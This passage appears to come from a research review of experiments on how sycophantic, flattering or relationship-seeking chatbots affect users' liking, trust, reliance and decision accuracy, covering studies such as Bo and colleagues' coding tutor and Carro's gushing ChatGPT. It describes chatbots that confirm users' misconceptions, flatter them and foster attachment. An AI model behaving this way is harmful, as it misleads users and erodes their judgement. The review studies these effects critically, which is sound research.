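People's first impressions of a chatbot may not last. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was.

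The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user by using a steering vector, a pattern they could add to or subtract from the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The chatbot's behavior ranged from cold and formal to joking, displaying emotion, talking about itself and showing a personal interest in the user. The experiment bears on sycophancy only indirectly because it did not vary agreement, but it shows how ratings of an appealing chatbot can change with use.

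In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the first kind fell and ratings of the second rose. Though they found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, people rated the two kinds almost equally helpful. The difference in helpfulness averaged only 0.2 points over the month and remained stable.

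Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking something from wanting it, meaning the desire to seek it out or continue with it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting things they enjoy less and less. The researchers' main measure related to wanting was how sad people felt each week when their conversations ended. This sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose faster with them over the month. People who had used these versions also expressed a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. So wanting grew while the chatbots' appeal declined, although most of the growth in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

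The researchers also looked at individual participants, because averages could hide people whose liking and wanting moved together. Wanting rose while liking fell in 23% of participants. The researchers estimated that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

At the end of the study, participants could choose to spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Kirk and colleagues included this choice as a behavioural check on the questionnaires. Participants who said goodbye had reported much more sadness about conversations ending (65.6 against 35.9), which suggests that the questionnaire measured something real. On average, though, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking versions than to relationship-avoiding ones. Moderately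 relationship-seeking versions received the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also received many. The behaviour therefore only partly supports the difference that people reported.

The researchers also report a "reliance" score, which was 2.7 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It combined people's answers about wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot, acting on its advice and using its information. Because no one observed whether they followed the advice, the score is closer to reported trust than to the behaviour that a switch fraction measures.

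A separate group of 1,506 people talked to the chatbot once and answered questions a month later. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on their intention to seek AI companionship. This is a reason for caution about the intentions to return that people stated after a single encounter in the sycophancy experiments. Those intentions might fade within weeks, or they might grow with daily use, even as people came to enjoy the chatbot less.

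### What ratings can and cannot establish

When people answer several questions right after a conversation, a good general impression could raise all their answers. In the live chats that Cheng and colleagues ran, ratings of quality, both kinds of trust and likelihood of returning each rose by 0.43 to 0.61 points. A single good impression could explain this pattern, but so could four separate effects of similar size.

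People can tell the rating questions apart when they have reason to. Kirk and colleagues' participants found some chatbots more engaging but no more helpful, and Hall and Hart's participants enjoyed one chatbot more but felt they learned more from another. The human label raised moral trust about twice as much as performance trust. Researchers lose these distinctions when they ask only one question or average several into a single score.

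Most questionnaires measure trust when nothing is at stake. A participant who rates their trust in a chatbot 6 out of 7 loses nothing if it is wrong, so the rating can't show whether a user with a cold would take antibiotics on the chatbot's advice or call a pharmacist first.

Ratings can sometimes reveal an error even when the correct answers are unknown. Experiments assign people to chatbots at random, so the groups should be about equally intelligent on average. If one group then rates its own intelligence higher than the other group rates its own, the two averages can't both be accurate. The same reasoning applies to the live chats about real conflicts. Both groups should have been about equally to blame for their quarrels, so if there is a fact about who was to blame, at least one group misjudged its share on average. The comparison shows that a chatbot's stance distorted judgement in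 at least one group, but it doesn't show which.

This reasoning does not work for trust in the chatbot, because the groups are rating different chatbots and one may deserve more trust than the other. Suppose people give an agreeable chatbot an average trust rating of 5.4 and a critical one 5.0. If the agreeable chatbot is right on 80% of the questions they ask and the critical one on 60%, the higher rating makes sense. If the accuracies are reversed, the same ratings mean that people trust the less accurate chatbot more.

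If researchers knew how accurate the chatbots were, they could tell whether people trusted the less accurate one more, but not how excessive that trust was, because there is no known correct trust rating for a chatbot that is right 60% of the time. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for an estimate in the same units as accuracy, such as how many of the next 100 factual questions the chatbot would get right. If people who have talked to the agreeable chatbot say 85 and it gets 60 right, they have overestimated it by 25 questions, regardless of how much they liked it.

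## Experiments that record what people do with an agreeable chatbot

A person who predicts that a chatbot will get 85 of the next 100 questions right might still look up every answer. Some researchers therefore record what people do with a chatbot's advice, such as which of its suggestions they put into a computer program. Few experiments do this, and some of those test something slightly different from agreement.

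### Repairing programs with a chatbot that never objects

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) gave 24 undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs to repair. One predicted who had a high income, and the other which wines were good. Each contained four planted mistakes, such as training data in which one group outnumbered the other ten to one. The students knew only the basics of machine learning, so they were likely to have misconceptions that a chatbot could agree with.

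Each student repaired two programs, one with a highly sycophantic chatbot and one with a less sycophantic one. The researchers varied the order and which program went with which chatbot. Students first wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve it with the chatbot's help. The researchers encouraged them to start from their own ideas, because in pilot sessions the two chatbots behaved similarly when people just asked what was wrong with the code. Sycophancy probably makes less difference to people who ask open questions.

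The researchers gave each repaired program an F1 score, which is high only if the program finds most of the cases it is looking for and raises few false alarms. They then worked out how much of the possible improvement the student had made:

relative improvement = (student's F1 − starting F1) / (F1 with the planted mistakes fixed − starting F1)

If the faulty program scores 0.20 and the fully repaired one scores 0.60, a student whose program scores 0.40 has made 50% of the possible improvement. A student who makes the program worse gets a negative score.

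Students averaged 49.3% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one. The 4.8% is not reliably different from zero. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few students, and the reported test result implies a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 72 percentage points.

Before and after using each chatbot, students also rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Their initially wrong beliefs became more accurate with the less sycophantic chatbot and did not clearly change with the sycophantic one. Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but on this quiz the sycophantic chatbot seems to have left wrong beliefs unchanged rather than strengthening them.

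### How the researchers counted overreliance

Two researchers went through the records of all 48 sessions. They labelled each question, reply and change to the code, then grouped these events into episodes with a single aim, such as getting one feature to work. They put each episode into one of five categories:

| Category | What happens in the episode |
|---|---|
| Overreliance | The student raises a mistaken idea, the chatbot confirms it, and the student acts on it |
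| Appropriate reliance on oneself | The student raises a mistaken idea, the chatbot confirms it, and the student ignores the reply |
| Appropriate reliance on the chatbot | The chatbot gives helpful advice and the student uses it well |
| Underreliance | The chatbot gives helpful advice and the student ignores it |
| Conceptual | The student asks about a concept or definition and changes no code |

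The researchers compared their labels on six sessions. Their agreement averaged 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One of them had built the chatbots and run the sessions, and already had impressions of how each chatbot had affected people. Those impressions could have influenced the labels, but not the F1 scores.

Students raised mistaken ideas with both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both at similar rates. But the sycophantic chatbot confirmed far more of their mistakes, so they spent much more time overrelying on it. One student asked it about a mistaken idea, received irrelevant code, and spent several turns trying to get it to run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards.

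Some of this difference follows from the definition of overreliance, which counts an episode only if the chatbot confirms a mistaken idea. The less sycophantic chatbot seldom did this, so even a student who believed everything it said would have had few chances to overrely. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agreement made students more willing to take advice. They seem to have been about equally willing with both chatbots, but the more sycophantic one gave worse advice.

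This still suggests poor calibration, because students who could tell good advice from bad should have followed the sycophantic chatbot less. They also rated the two chatbots similarly for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, but the researchers chose the sample size to detect differences of about 0.6 standard deviations, so they could have missed smaller ones. Students did notice some difference between the chatbots. They rated the less sycophantic one higher for helping them consider alternative ideas, and thought they had improved the program more with it.

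In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 24 students (71%) described no difference related to sycophancy. Twelve noticed no difference at all, and the other five mentioned differences in things such as formatting or tone. Some students blamed themselves for what the sycophantic chatbot had done. One attributed a poor result to asking irrelevant or uninformed questions, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because the questions were not open enough.

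One student believed that the income program couldn't be overfitting, or learning the training examples so closely that it did badly on new ones. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly said that it was overfitting and suggested a fix, which the student ignored. Still convinced that the chatbot had been wrong, the student lost trust in it and later gave it a low rating for reliability.

### A corrective chatbot with inside information

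Bo and colleagues found that the less sycophantic chatbot was more corrective than usual simply because it was given the student's likely misconceptions. A separate model, which had a list of the planted mistakes and their solutions, inferred these misconceptions from each question and passed them to whichever chatbot the student was using. Only the sycophantic chatbot had instructions to affirm the student's beliefs and never correct them.

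Agreement and accuracy therefore varied together. When the researchers tested the chatbots on questions containing misconceptions, an AI judge considered the less sycophantic one more accurate in 68% of comparisons and the sycophantic one more accurate in 23%. On questions without misconceptions, there was no significant difference. This design is a fair way to study the harm of factual sycophancy, since a chatbot that agrees with mistakes will be wrong more often. But it can't show whether students would have trusted an agreeable chatbot more than a blunt one that gave equally good advice.

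The experiment also had no group working without a chatbot, so the students who made almost no progress with the sycophantic one might have made little progress alone. The 44.5-point gap combines any harm from agreement with the benefit of an unusually well-informed tutor.

### Choosing whether to keep using the chatbot

An earlier experiment let people stop using the chatbot. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Participants gave a first answer, consulted a chatbot (required for the first question, optional for the other two), and then gave a final answer. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to agree enthusiastically with whatever the user believed.

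In the standard group, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 in the sycophantic group. By this measure, sycophancy reduced reliance. Carro did not report how many final answers were right, so the result doesn't show whether the people who stopped following the sycophantic chatbot made better decisions.

It is also unclear whether the 29 were relying on the chatbot. As with the echoing adviser, someone who thought the reply worthless and kept their own answer would still count as trusting the chatbot. In the standard group, by contrast, following the chatbot could mean changing one's answer.

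Carro told half of each group the right answer after each question and did not tell the other half. In the sycophantic group, 16 people who were not told the right answers followed the chatbot throughout, yet 15 of them said its answers were neither reliable nor accurate. Twelve of the 16 gave its tendency to agree with them as the reason. They were not allowed to look anything up, so they may have kept their first guesses because they had nothing better to go on.

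Whether people chose to consult the chatbot again would be a clearer measure, but the published count combines people who stopped consulting it with people who consulted it and then rejected its answer. The decision to stop may not show distrust either, because participants earned a flat £1.50 and had little reason to spend time typing questions to a chatbot that would only repeat their answers. Carro had also told them they could continue if they found the chatbot trustworthy and useful, which may have encouraged them to treat the choice as a judgment of it.

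The compulsory first question gave everyone some experience of the chatbot before they chose, but it also means that one of the three uses in the main count was not voluntary.

Carro rejected another 70 participants (41%). Some had not followed the instructions, and others had used a sycophantic chatbot that malfunctioned and put accuracy first. Only the sycophantic group could lose people for the second reason, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable. Carro does not give the number of rejections in each group, and in an extreme case the rejections could have reversed the result. Suppose 55 of the 70 came from the sycophantic group and would have followed the chatbot, while the other 15 came from the standard group and would not have. Including them would give 84 followers out of 105 (80%) in the sycophantic group and 47 out of 65 (72%) in the standard group.

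Trust scores on the questionnaire rose in the group that used standard ChatGPT. In the sycophantic group, they fell significantly among people who learned the right answers, but not among the others. All these changes were smaller than one point on a 5-point scale.

Carro mainly cautions that the chatbot's agreement was highly exaggerated, so either its gushing tone or its lack of substance could have put people off. Many participants noticed something odd. In the sycophantic group, 38% said they would use language models again under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT. People may be less suspicious of a chatbot that agrees in a more ordinary way, as most of Bo and colleagues' students were.

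### A warm tone and a log of web pages

Because Carro banned looking things up, that study could not measure whether people leave an answer unchecked, which is an important sign of reliance. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let people check. Their 199 participants answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was right for three of the six. Participants could ask the chatbot follow-up questions, search the web or use any other source, while a browser extension logged the web addresses they visited.

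Some participants saw neutral answers, and others saw the same answers in a warm style, with emojis, emotional words, a friendly ending and the opening "Amazing question!" The experiment tests warmth and a little praise. It doesn't test agreement, because participants had not told the chatbot what they thought before it answered.

When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version (p = .030). The estimate was nearly as large when the chatbot was right, but was not quite statistically significant (p = .057). The two estimates are too similar to show that warmth increases agreement more when the chatbot is wrong, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers. Across all six questions, the effect of warmth on agreement was also not significant (p = .077).

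Warmth had no clear effect on accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. Overreliance can change without affecting accuracy when a question has more than two options. Here each question had four, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

There was no clear effect on checking either. People's habits mattered much more. For each of the six questions, 82 participants opened at least one non-AI page, while 63 never opened one. People who generally consulted more AI sources did better, but opening more non-AI pages did not predict better answers, so the number of pages someone opens is a poor guide to how well they have checked.

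People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude that participants brought with them, but measured it after the task. By then the chatbot had given three wrong answers, and its style might have affected people's trust. They also held trust constant when they estimated the effect of warmth, which would hide some of that effect if warmth works partly by raising trust.

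The browser log is better evidence than people's own reports of whether they checked, but it has limits. It recorded which pages people opened but not what they read there. Participants could delete addresses from the log, and some may have used another browser window to avoid it. Most people who began the survey dropped out after the introduction, which the researchers attribute to the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical chatbot users.

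### Decisions with and without a conversation

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,510 people that included a condition without a chatbot, so it could test whether a sycophantic chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot. Each person completed 10 of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill or deciding how much of $3 to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided without help, talked to a chatbot meant to resemble ordinary consumer products, or talked to a version instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning.

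The ordinary version was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the person's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

The researchers compared the final decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions, such as towards giving a lot or giving little in the sharing task. If a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already leaned, the gap between the groups should grow. Because this method compares group averages, it works even when a chatbot agrees with everyone.

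Without a chatbot, the average gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary version reduced it by 0.22, or about a fifth, although 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that the gap would grow. With the more sycophantic version, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot, so the extra sycophancy removed most of the chatbot's influence on decisions but didn't make them more extreme.

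The more the chatbot agreed with people in this experiment, the less their decisions visibly changed. This could be because people ignored the more sycophantic chatbot, or because its support for their leanings offset the useful objections it still raised. The averages are consistent with both explanations.

On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were about 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary version than when they decided alone. They also became more confident, and at least some of that extra confidence was justified. Their confidence also rose on matters of preference, where there was no correct answer to check it against.

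Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some sycophancy and make allowances for it. After talking to the ordinary version, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did. Bo and colleagues likewise found that sycophancy did less damage to the beliefs of frequent users. Neither team could assign people to be frequent users, so something else about them might explain the difference.

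Participants liked the more sycophantic version slightly less. On 5-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later conversation, though that difference was not significant at the 5% level. These results are consistent with the higher ratings that Cheng and colleagues found for agreement, because they compared approval with disapproval, whereas both versions here were agreeable. People may already have had enough agreement.

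*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), which also included a no-advice group, shows that advisers with better ratings don't always have more influence. Participants rated AI advisers well above human ones for giving reliable information (4.59 against 3.21), but neither kind of advice detectably changed their behaviour when money was at stake. The experiment did not vary sycophancy, so it can't show whether a more agreeable AI would have had more influence.

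### Examples that fit the user's theory

A chatbot can also mislead people without making a false statement. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Participants guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right, and received another set of numbers from a chatbot. They guessed and rated three times in total.

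Many people would guess that the numbers go up by two. A chatbot could reinforce this guess by showing them 8, 10, 12, which fits both their rule and the true one. Seeing 2, 8, 14, which fits only the true rule, would show them that their guess was wrong.

Batista and Griffiths varied how the chatbot chose its examples:

| Chatbot's behaviour | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
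| Gave random examples of the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Confirmed the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The group that found the rule most often also lost the most confidence, so ranking the chatbots by how sure people felt would have almost reversed their ranking by how much they helped. People in the random group were more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the confirming group), so the figures may overstate or understate the difference in confidence between the groups.

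The share of people who found the rule did not differ statistically significantly between the confirming and contradicting chatbots. The benefit of random examples is clearer, but it came from giving people better evidence, not from making the chatbot less agreeable. In a fifth group, where the chatbot praised people's thinking but had no instructions about which examples to choose, 11.8% found the rule. This gives no sign that people did worse with praise than with the ordinary chatbot.

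This experiment measured people's accuracy and confidence, but not whether they liked or trusted the chatbot. Their extra confidence was in their own theory. They may have assumed that the chatbot chose examples to help them find the rule, but the results can't show how much they trusted it.

### Results by measure

In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people rated the accuracy-first chatbot 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust on 5-point scales, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline version, which was itself fairly sycophantic.

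Each row of the table compares the first condition named with the second, and a dash means there is no result. Only the experiment by Bo and colleagues, which studied 24 students, has an entry in every column. No larger experiment in the table has entries for both reported trust and decision accuracy.

| Study and comparison | Liking | Satisfaction | Reported trust | Reliance | Decision accuracy |
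|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogg and Nass: flattery vs generic feedback | Higher | Higher | — | — | — |
| Cheng and colleagues: approval vs disapproval | — | Higher | Higher | Fewer apologies in role-played letters | — |
| Rathje and colleagues: sycophantic vs disagreeable | Higher | Higher | Seemed less biased | — | — |
| Hall and Hart: validating vs challenging | Higher | Higher | — | — | — |
| Naveed and Fain, ratings only: baseline vs accuracy-first | — | Higher | Higher | — | — |
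| Bo and colleagues: high vs low sycophancy | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | Similar overall, more overreliance | Lower |
| Carro: exaggerated sycophancy vs standard ChatGPT | — | — | Lower when people learned the answers | Lower, but hard to interpret | — |
| Conlon and Schwardmann: more sycophantic vs ordinary chatbot | Slightly lower | Slightly lower | — | Less movement from first leanings | — |
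| Conlon and Schwardmann: ordinary chatbot vs none | — | — | — | Opposing groups moved closer | Higher |
| Batista and Griffiths: ordinary chatbot vs random examples | — | — | — | — | Lower |
| Yazan and colleagues: warm vs neutral tone | Seemed warmer | — | — | More agreement with wrong answers | No clear difference |

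## When agreement raises reported trust and when it lowers it

Experiments have found different effects of sycophancy on reported trust. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot more when it approved of their conduct. In Carro's experiment, trust in a gushing chatbot fell among people who learned the right answers. Students in Bo and colleagues' experiment rated a sycophantic assistant about as reliable as a corrective one. The experiments differed in how much the chatbot praised people, what they discussed with it, which chatbot served as the comparison and how the researchers asked about trust, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. The best test of each explanation is an experiment that randomly varies that one feature and measures trust, but researchers have done this for only some of the features.

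### Praise from a chatbot that changes its opinion

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied whether a chatbot agreed with people separately from whether it praised them. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. Opinion on this topic had split almost evenly in a pretest, with 45% in favour and 40% against.

Every chatbot opened with a neutral overview and then asked for the person's view. Some then gave supporters only the benefits and sceptics only the risks, while the others kept presenting both sides. In each group, some chatbots added praise such as "That's an excellent point!", and the rest had instructions to stay neutral and professional.

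Afterwards, participants rated how artificial or insincere the chatbot had seemed, and whether it was pretending in order to please its users. The researchers reversed these ratings to give an authenticity score from 1 to 7:

| | Adapted to the person's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| **Praised the person** | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| **Neutral tone** | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Adapting lowered authenticity by 0.48 points when the chatbot praised people and raised it by 0.38 points when the chatbot did not praise them. The difference between these effects was statistically significant (p = .033). Sun and Wang also call the drop with praise significant, but neither effect is clearly different from zero on its own, judging by their standard errors. The experiment gives fair evidence that praise changes how people respond to agreement, and weaker evidence that agreement raises or lowers authenticity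 either with or without praise.

The evidence on trust is less direct, because Sun and Wang do not report a simple comparison of trust between the four groups. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another measured variable, in this case how authentic participants found the chatbot. Through authenticity, adapting was linked to lower trust when the chatbot praised people and to higher trust when it was neutral. But the study measured perceived authenticity rather than randomly assigning it, so participants who distrusted the chatbot for another reason, such as weak arguments, might have rated it as less authentic as a result.

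The experiment also found two ways sycophancy could raise trust. Adapting made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, which was associated with a higher opinion of the chatbot's competence. Praise made the chatbot seem more like a social partner, which was also associated with more trust. A chatbot that praises and adapts could therefore gain trust in both ways while losing it by seeming inauthentic. Sun and Wang do not report the net effect.

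Participants' comments fit the authenticity explanation. Twenty-six people were sceptical of the chatbot that praised them and adapted to their views, which is nearly half of that group if the four groups were about equal in size. One compared it to a human "yes man". A participant whose chatbot adapted in a neutral tone also noticed the agreement, but thought it agreed because they had made good points.

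The two tones were less distinct than Sun and Wang intended. Participants rated the praising chatbots 4.97 out of 7 for qualities such as friendliness and encouragement, and the neutral ones 4.81. The neutral chatbots also wrote more formally, so the effect may not be due to praise alone.

Still, Cheng and colleagues found something similar when they varied the tone of written replies. Their estimates imply that agreement raised moral trust by about 0.6 points in a machine-like reply and by almost nothing in a warm one. So two experiments that assigned tone at random suggest that an effusive or friendly manner can reduce the trust a chatbot gains by agreeing, though neither shows that agreeing in that manner lowers trust overall.

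### Whether people notice the sycophancy

People may lose trust in a chatbot when they realise it would have agreed with whatever they said. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how users come to realise this. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, dating from the second half of 2025.

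Some users recognised stock praise at the start of replies, and others tested ChatGPT. One proposed deliberately weak business ideas and found that ChatGPT approved them all. Users also compared its answers with those of other chatbots, or asked the same question with a different slant to see whether the answer changed. These are sensible tests, because if a chatbot also approves bad ideas, its approval isn't evidence that an idea is good. One user complained that ChatGPT accepted every correction, even mistaken ones, and concluded that its evaluations could not be trusted.

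Users who noticed sycophancy did not always distrust the chatbot. Some learned to skip the compliments and read the rest. Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, valued the affirmation as emotional support. Noshin and colleagues estimate that trust problems came up in about 1.3% of the discussions, while negative feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour appeared in 9.5% and positive feelings in 10.0%.

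These percentages are rough because they come from word lists. The 73 search terms included "bias", "letter" and "press", so some posts probably had nothing to do with sycophancy, and an emotion word list can misclassify a post that quotes ChatGPT's praise to mock it. More importantly, people chose to post. Users who never noticed sycophancy had no reason to write about it, and those who noticed but didn't mind had little reason. The posts show that noticing sycophancy can lead to distrust, but not how often.

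An experiment can avoid this problem by choosing which participants get help noticing sycophancy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) did this for manipulation more generally, giving some participants an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics. These 238 people rated the chatbot's good intentions at 3.51 out of 7, compared with 5.02 among the 250 without the interface. They also rated it less reliable (3.23 against 4.78). Exposing a chatbot's tactics can evidently lower trust a great deal, although part of the drop may come from the interface's suggestion that something is wrong.

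*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about sycophancy itself. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The researchers measured influence by asking people how right they felt in a conflict and whether they intended to make amends. A person may therefore become warier of a sycophantic chatbot and still accept its view of a conflict.

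Without such help, most of Bo and colleagues' students noticed no sycophancy and rated the two chatbots similarly, while many of Carro's participants noticed something odd about their chatbot. This fits the idea that noticing sycophancy lowers trust, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish it.

### Factual questions and personal advice

Agreement might win trust in personal matters, where people often want support, and lose it on factual questions, where they may discover that the chatbot was wrong. The experiments fit this idea only loosely:

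| Experiment | What people discussed | What the comparison chatbot did | Reported trust in the more agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Disapproved of the person's conduct | Higher |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions | Put accuracy first | Higher for the default version |
| Sun and Wang | Self-driving cars | Presented both sides | Seemed to depend on tone |
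| Bo and colleagues | Faulty programs | Corrected likely misconceptions | No clear difference |
| Carro | Factual questions | Behaved as standard ChatGPT | Lower when people learned the answers |

The experiments in the table differ in much more than topic. In Carro's experiment, the feedback may matter more than the kind of question. Two experiments dealt with public issues, which are neither personal problems nor questions with an agreed answer.

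A direct test would have the same chatbots agree to the same degree on both kinds of question and compare people's trust. None of these experiments did that. Conlon and Schwardmann came closest, because they used the same chatbots for questions with correct answers and for matters of preference, but they did not measure reported trust. The Reddit posts offer some support, since users welcomed affirmation in times of distress and complained about it at work. But those users chose what to ask, and people looking for comfort may differ from people looking for business advice. For now, this explanation rests on comparisons across studies.

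### What the comparison chatbot does

There is better evidence that the choice of comparison chatbot matters. In the discussion experiment by Naveed and Fain, 200 people each talked to one of four versions of the same model: accuracy-first, default, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. On a 5-point scale, trust was 0.52 points higher for the default version than for the accuracy-first one (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78), but it did not differ significantly between the default version and either sycophantic version.

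Researchers could have concluded that sycophancy raises trust if they had tested only the accuracy-first and default versions, or that it makes no difference if they had tested only the default and strongly sycophantic versions.

The default version itself tended to agree with users. On three sets of two-option questions in which the user stated a view, Naveed and Fain found that it sided with the user 72% to 80% of the time, while an impartial model would do so about half the time. In tests based on requests for advice and similar messages, it validated the user in 78% of its replies, compared with 50% for the accuracy-first version and 94% for each sycophantic version. People using the default version already had plenty of agreement, so more of it may have added little. With only about 50 people per version, though, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

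Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" replies about personal conflicts as approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to achieve. Without one, researchers can mistake trust lost through disapproval for trust gained through approval. Suppose average trust is 4.6 for a disapproving chatbot, 5.0 for a truly neutral one and 5.1 for an approving one. In an experiment without the neutral chatbot, approval would appear to raise trust by 0.5 points, when it raises trust by only 0.1 and disapproval lowers it by 0.4.

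When a sycophantic chatbot is compared with one that corrects users, as Bo and colleagues did, the two differ in accuracy as well as agreement. People might trust the corrective chatbot more for being right or less for contradicting them, and these effects could cancel out.

Trust also depends on the amount of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people rate replies to personal and work conflicts at five levels, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". People perceived more sycophancy as the level rose, but their trust and their ratings of competence did not change in a straight line. Two experiments that compare different levels could therefore get opposite results for trust.

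### What the trust questions ask

Researchers also measure "trust" with very different questions. Naveed and Fain asked whether people trusted the chatbot's information and reasoning. Sun and Wang used three scales. For cognitive trust, people rated the chatbot between pairs of words such as "unreliable" and "reliable". The questions on affective trust included whether they would feel "a sense of personal loss" if they could no longer use the chatbot, which is closer to attachment. On the third scale, people rated whether they intended to keep using the chatbot and would recommend it.

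Two experiments suggest that the size of an effect depends on the question asked. In one, the reduced irritation that came with an adapting chatbot was linked to higher cognitive trust, but the estimate for affective trust was close to zero. In the other, on manipulative tactics, people with the interface rated the chatbot 1.78 points lower on ethics but only 1.00 point lower on capability. Neither experiment shows that the same agreeable chatbot would gain trust on one questionnaire and lose it on another.

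Studies also differ in how they ask about sycophancy. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* measured perceived sycophancy with statements such as "The advice was aligned with my initial opinion." Participants whose initial opinion was right would also agree with that statement about an excellent adviser.

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a more specific measure in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. They wrote 30 statements based on dictionary definitions and earlier research. In the first of three studies, 291 people read a conversation between a chatbot and someone else, then rated how well the statements described the chatbot. The researchers looked for statements that people tended to rate similarly, dropped those that worked poorly and brought back others that seemed important. A second study, also with 291 people, used conversations with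 chatbots instructed to be either flattering or challenging and produced the final eight statements. A third study with 295 people broadly confirmed their structure.

The statements form three groups. Uncritical agreement covers supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning their assumptions. Obsequiousness covers excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to win the user's favor. Excitement covers enthusiasm about the conversation.

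The table shows how strongly each group correlated with trust and perceived empathy in the second and third studies. A correlation of 1 would mean that two ratings rose together in a perfect straight line, and 0 that they had no straight-line relationship.

| Perceived behaviour | Correlation with trust | Correlation with empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.34 and 0.34 |
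| Obsequiousness | −0.26 and −0.34 | 0.09 and −0.06 |
| Excitement | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.45 and 0.45 |
| All eight statements | −0.08 and −0.11 | 0.32 and 0.24 |

The overall score was barely related to trust, because obsequiousness and excitement had opposite associations with it. An experiment could therefore find higher or lower trust depending on which of the two its chatbot mostly displayed. Agreement was associated with empathy but not with trust, so a trust questionnaire about how considerate a chatbot is might favour an agreeable one more than a questionnaire about reliability would.

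These correlations between ratings do not show which rating influenced the other. Calling flattery "excessive" is already a criticism, and people who distrusted a chatbot for other reasons may have been more willing to make it. Rehani and colleagues also removed the statements about sincerity from their scale because those statements caused statistical problems, so the scale cannot be used to test Sun and Wang's explanation that praise makes agreement seem inauthentic.

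The raters were also judging other people's chats. An onlooker can see that the chatbot is siding with the user, while the user may think it has understood them. This could help explain why agreement raised trust in Cheng and colleagues' live chats but had no link with trust here. No experiment described so far has compared users with onlookers of the same conversations, so this too is a comparison across studies.

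### Different behaviours under one name

In a review of 70 papers, Ye and colleagues found the term "sycophancy" used for several behaviours. Some papers dealt with open agreement with factual errors, 30 with openly adopting a user's opinions, and 11 with openly endorsing a user's emotions. Another 16 dealt with favouring the user's opinion indirectly, for example by leaving out counterarguments. Some papers covered more than one of these behaviours.

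The trust experiments vary just as much in the kind of agreement they tested. Cheng and colleagues used a chatbot that endorsed what people had done, Carro used one that agreed enthusiastically with people's factual answers, and Sun and Wang used one that selected arguments to suit people's opinions. A finding about one kind of agreement may not apply to the others.

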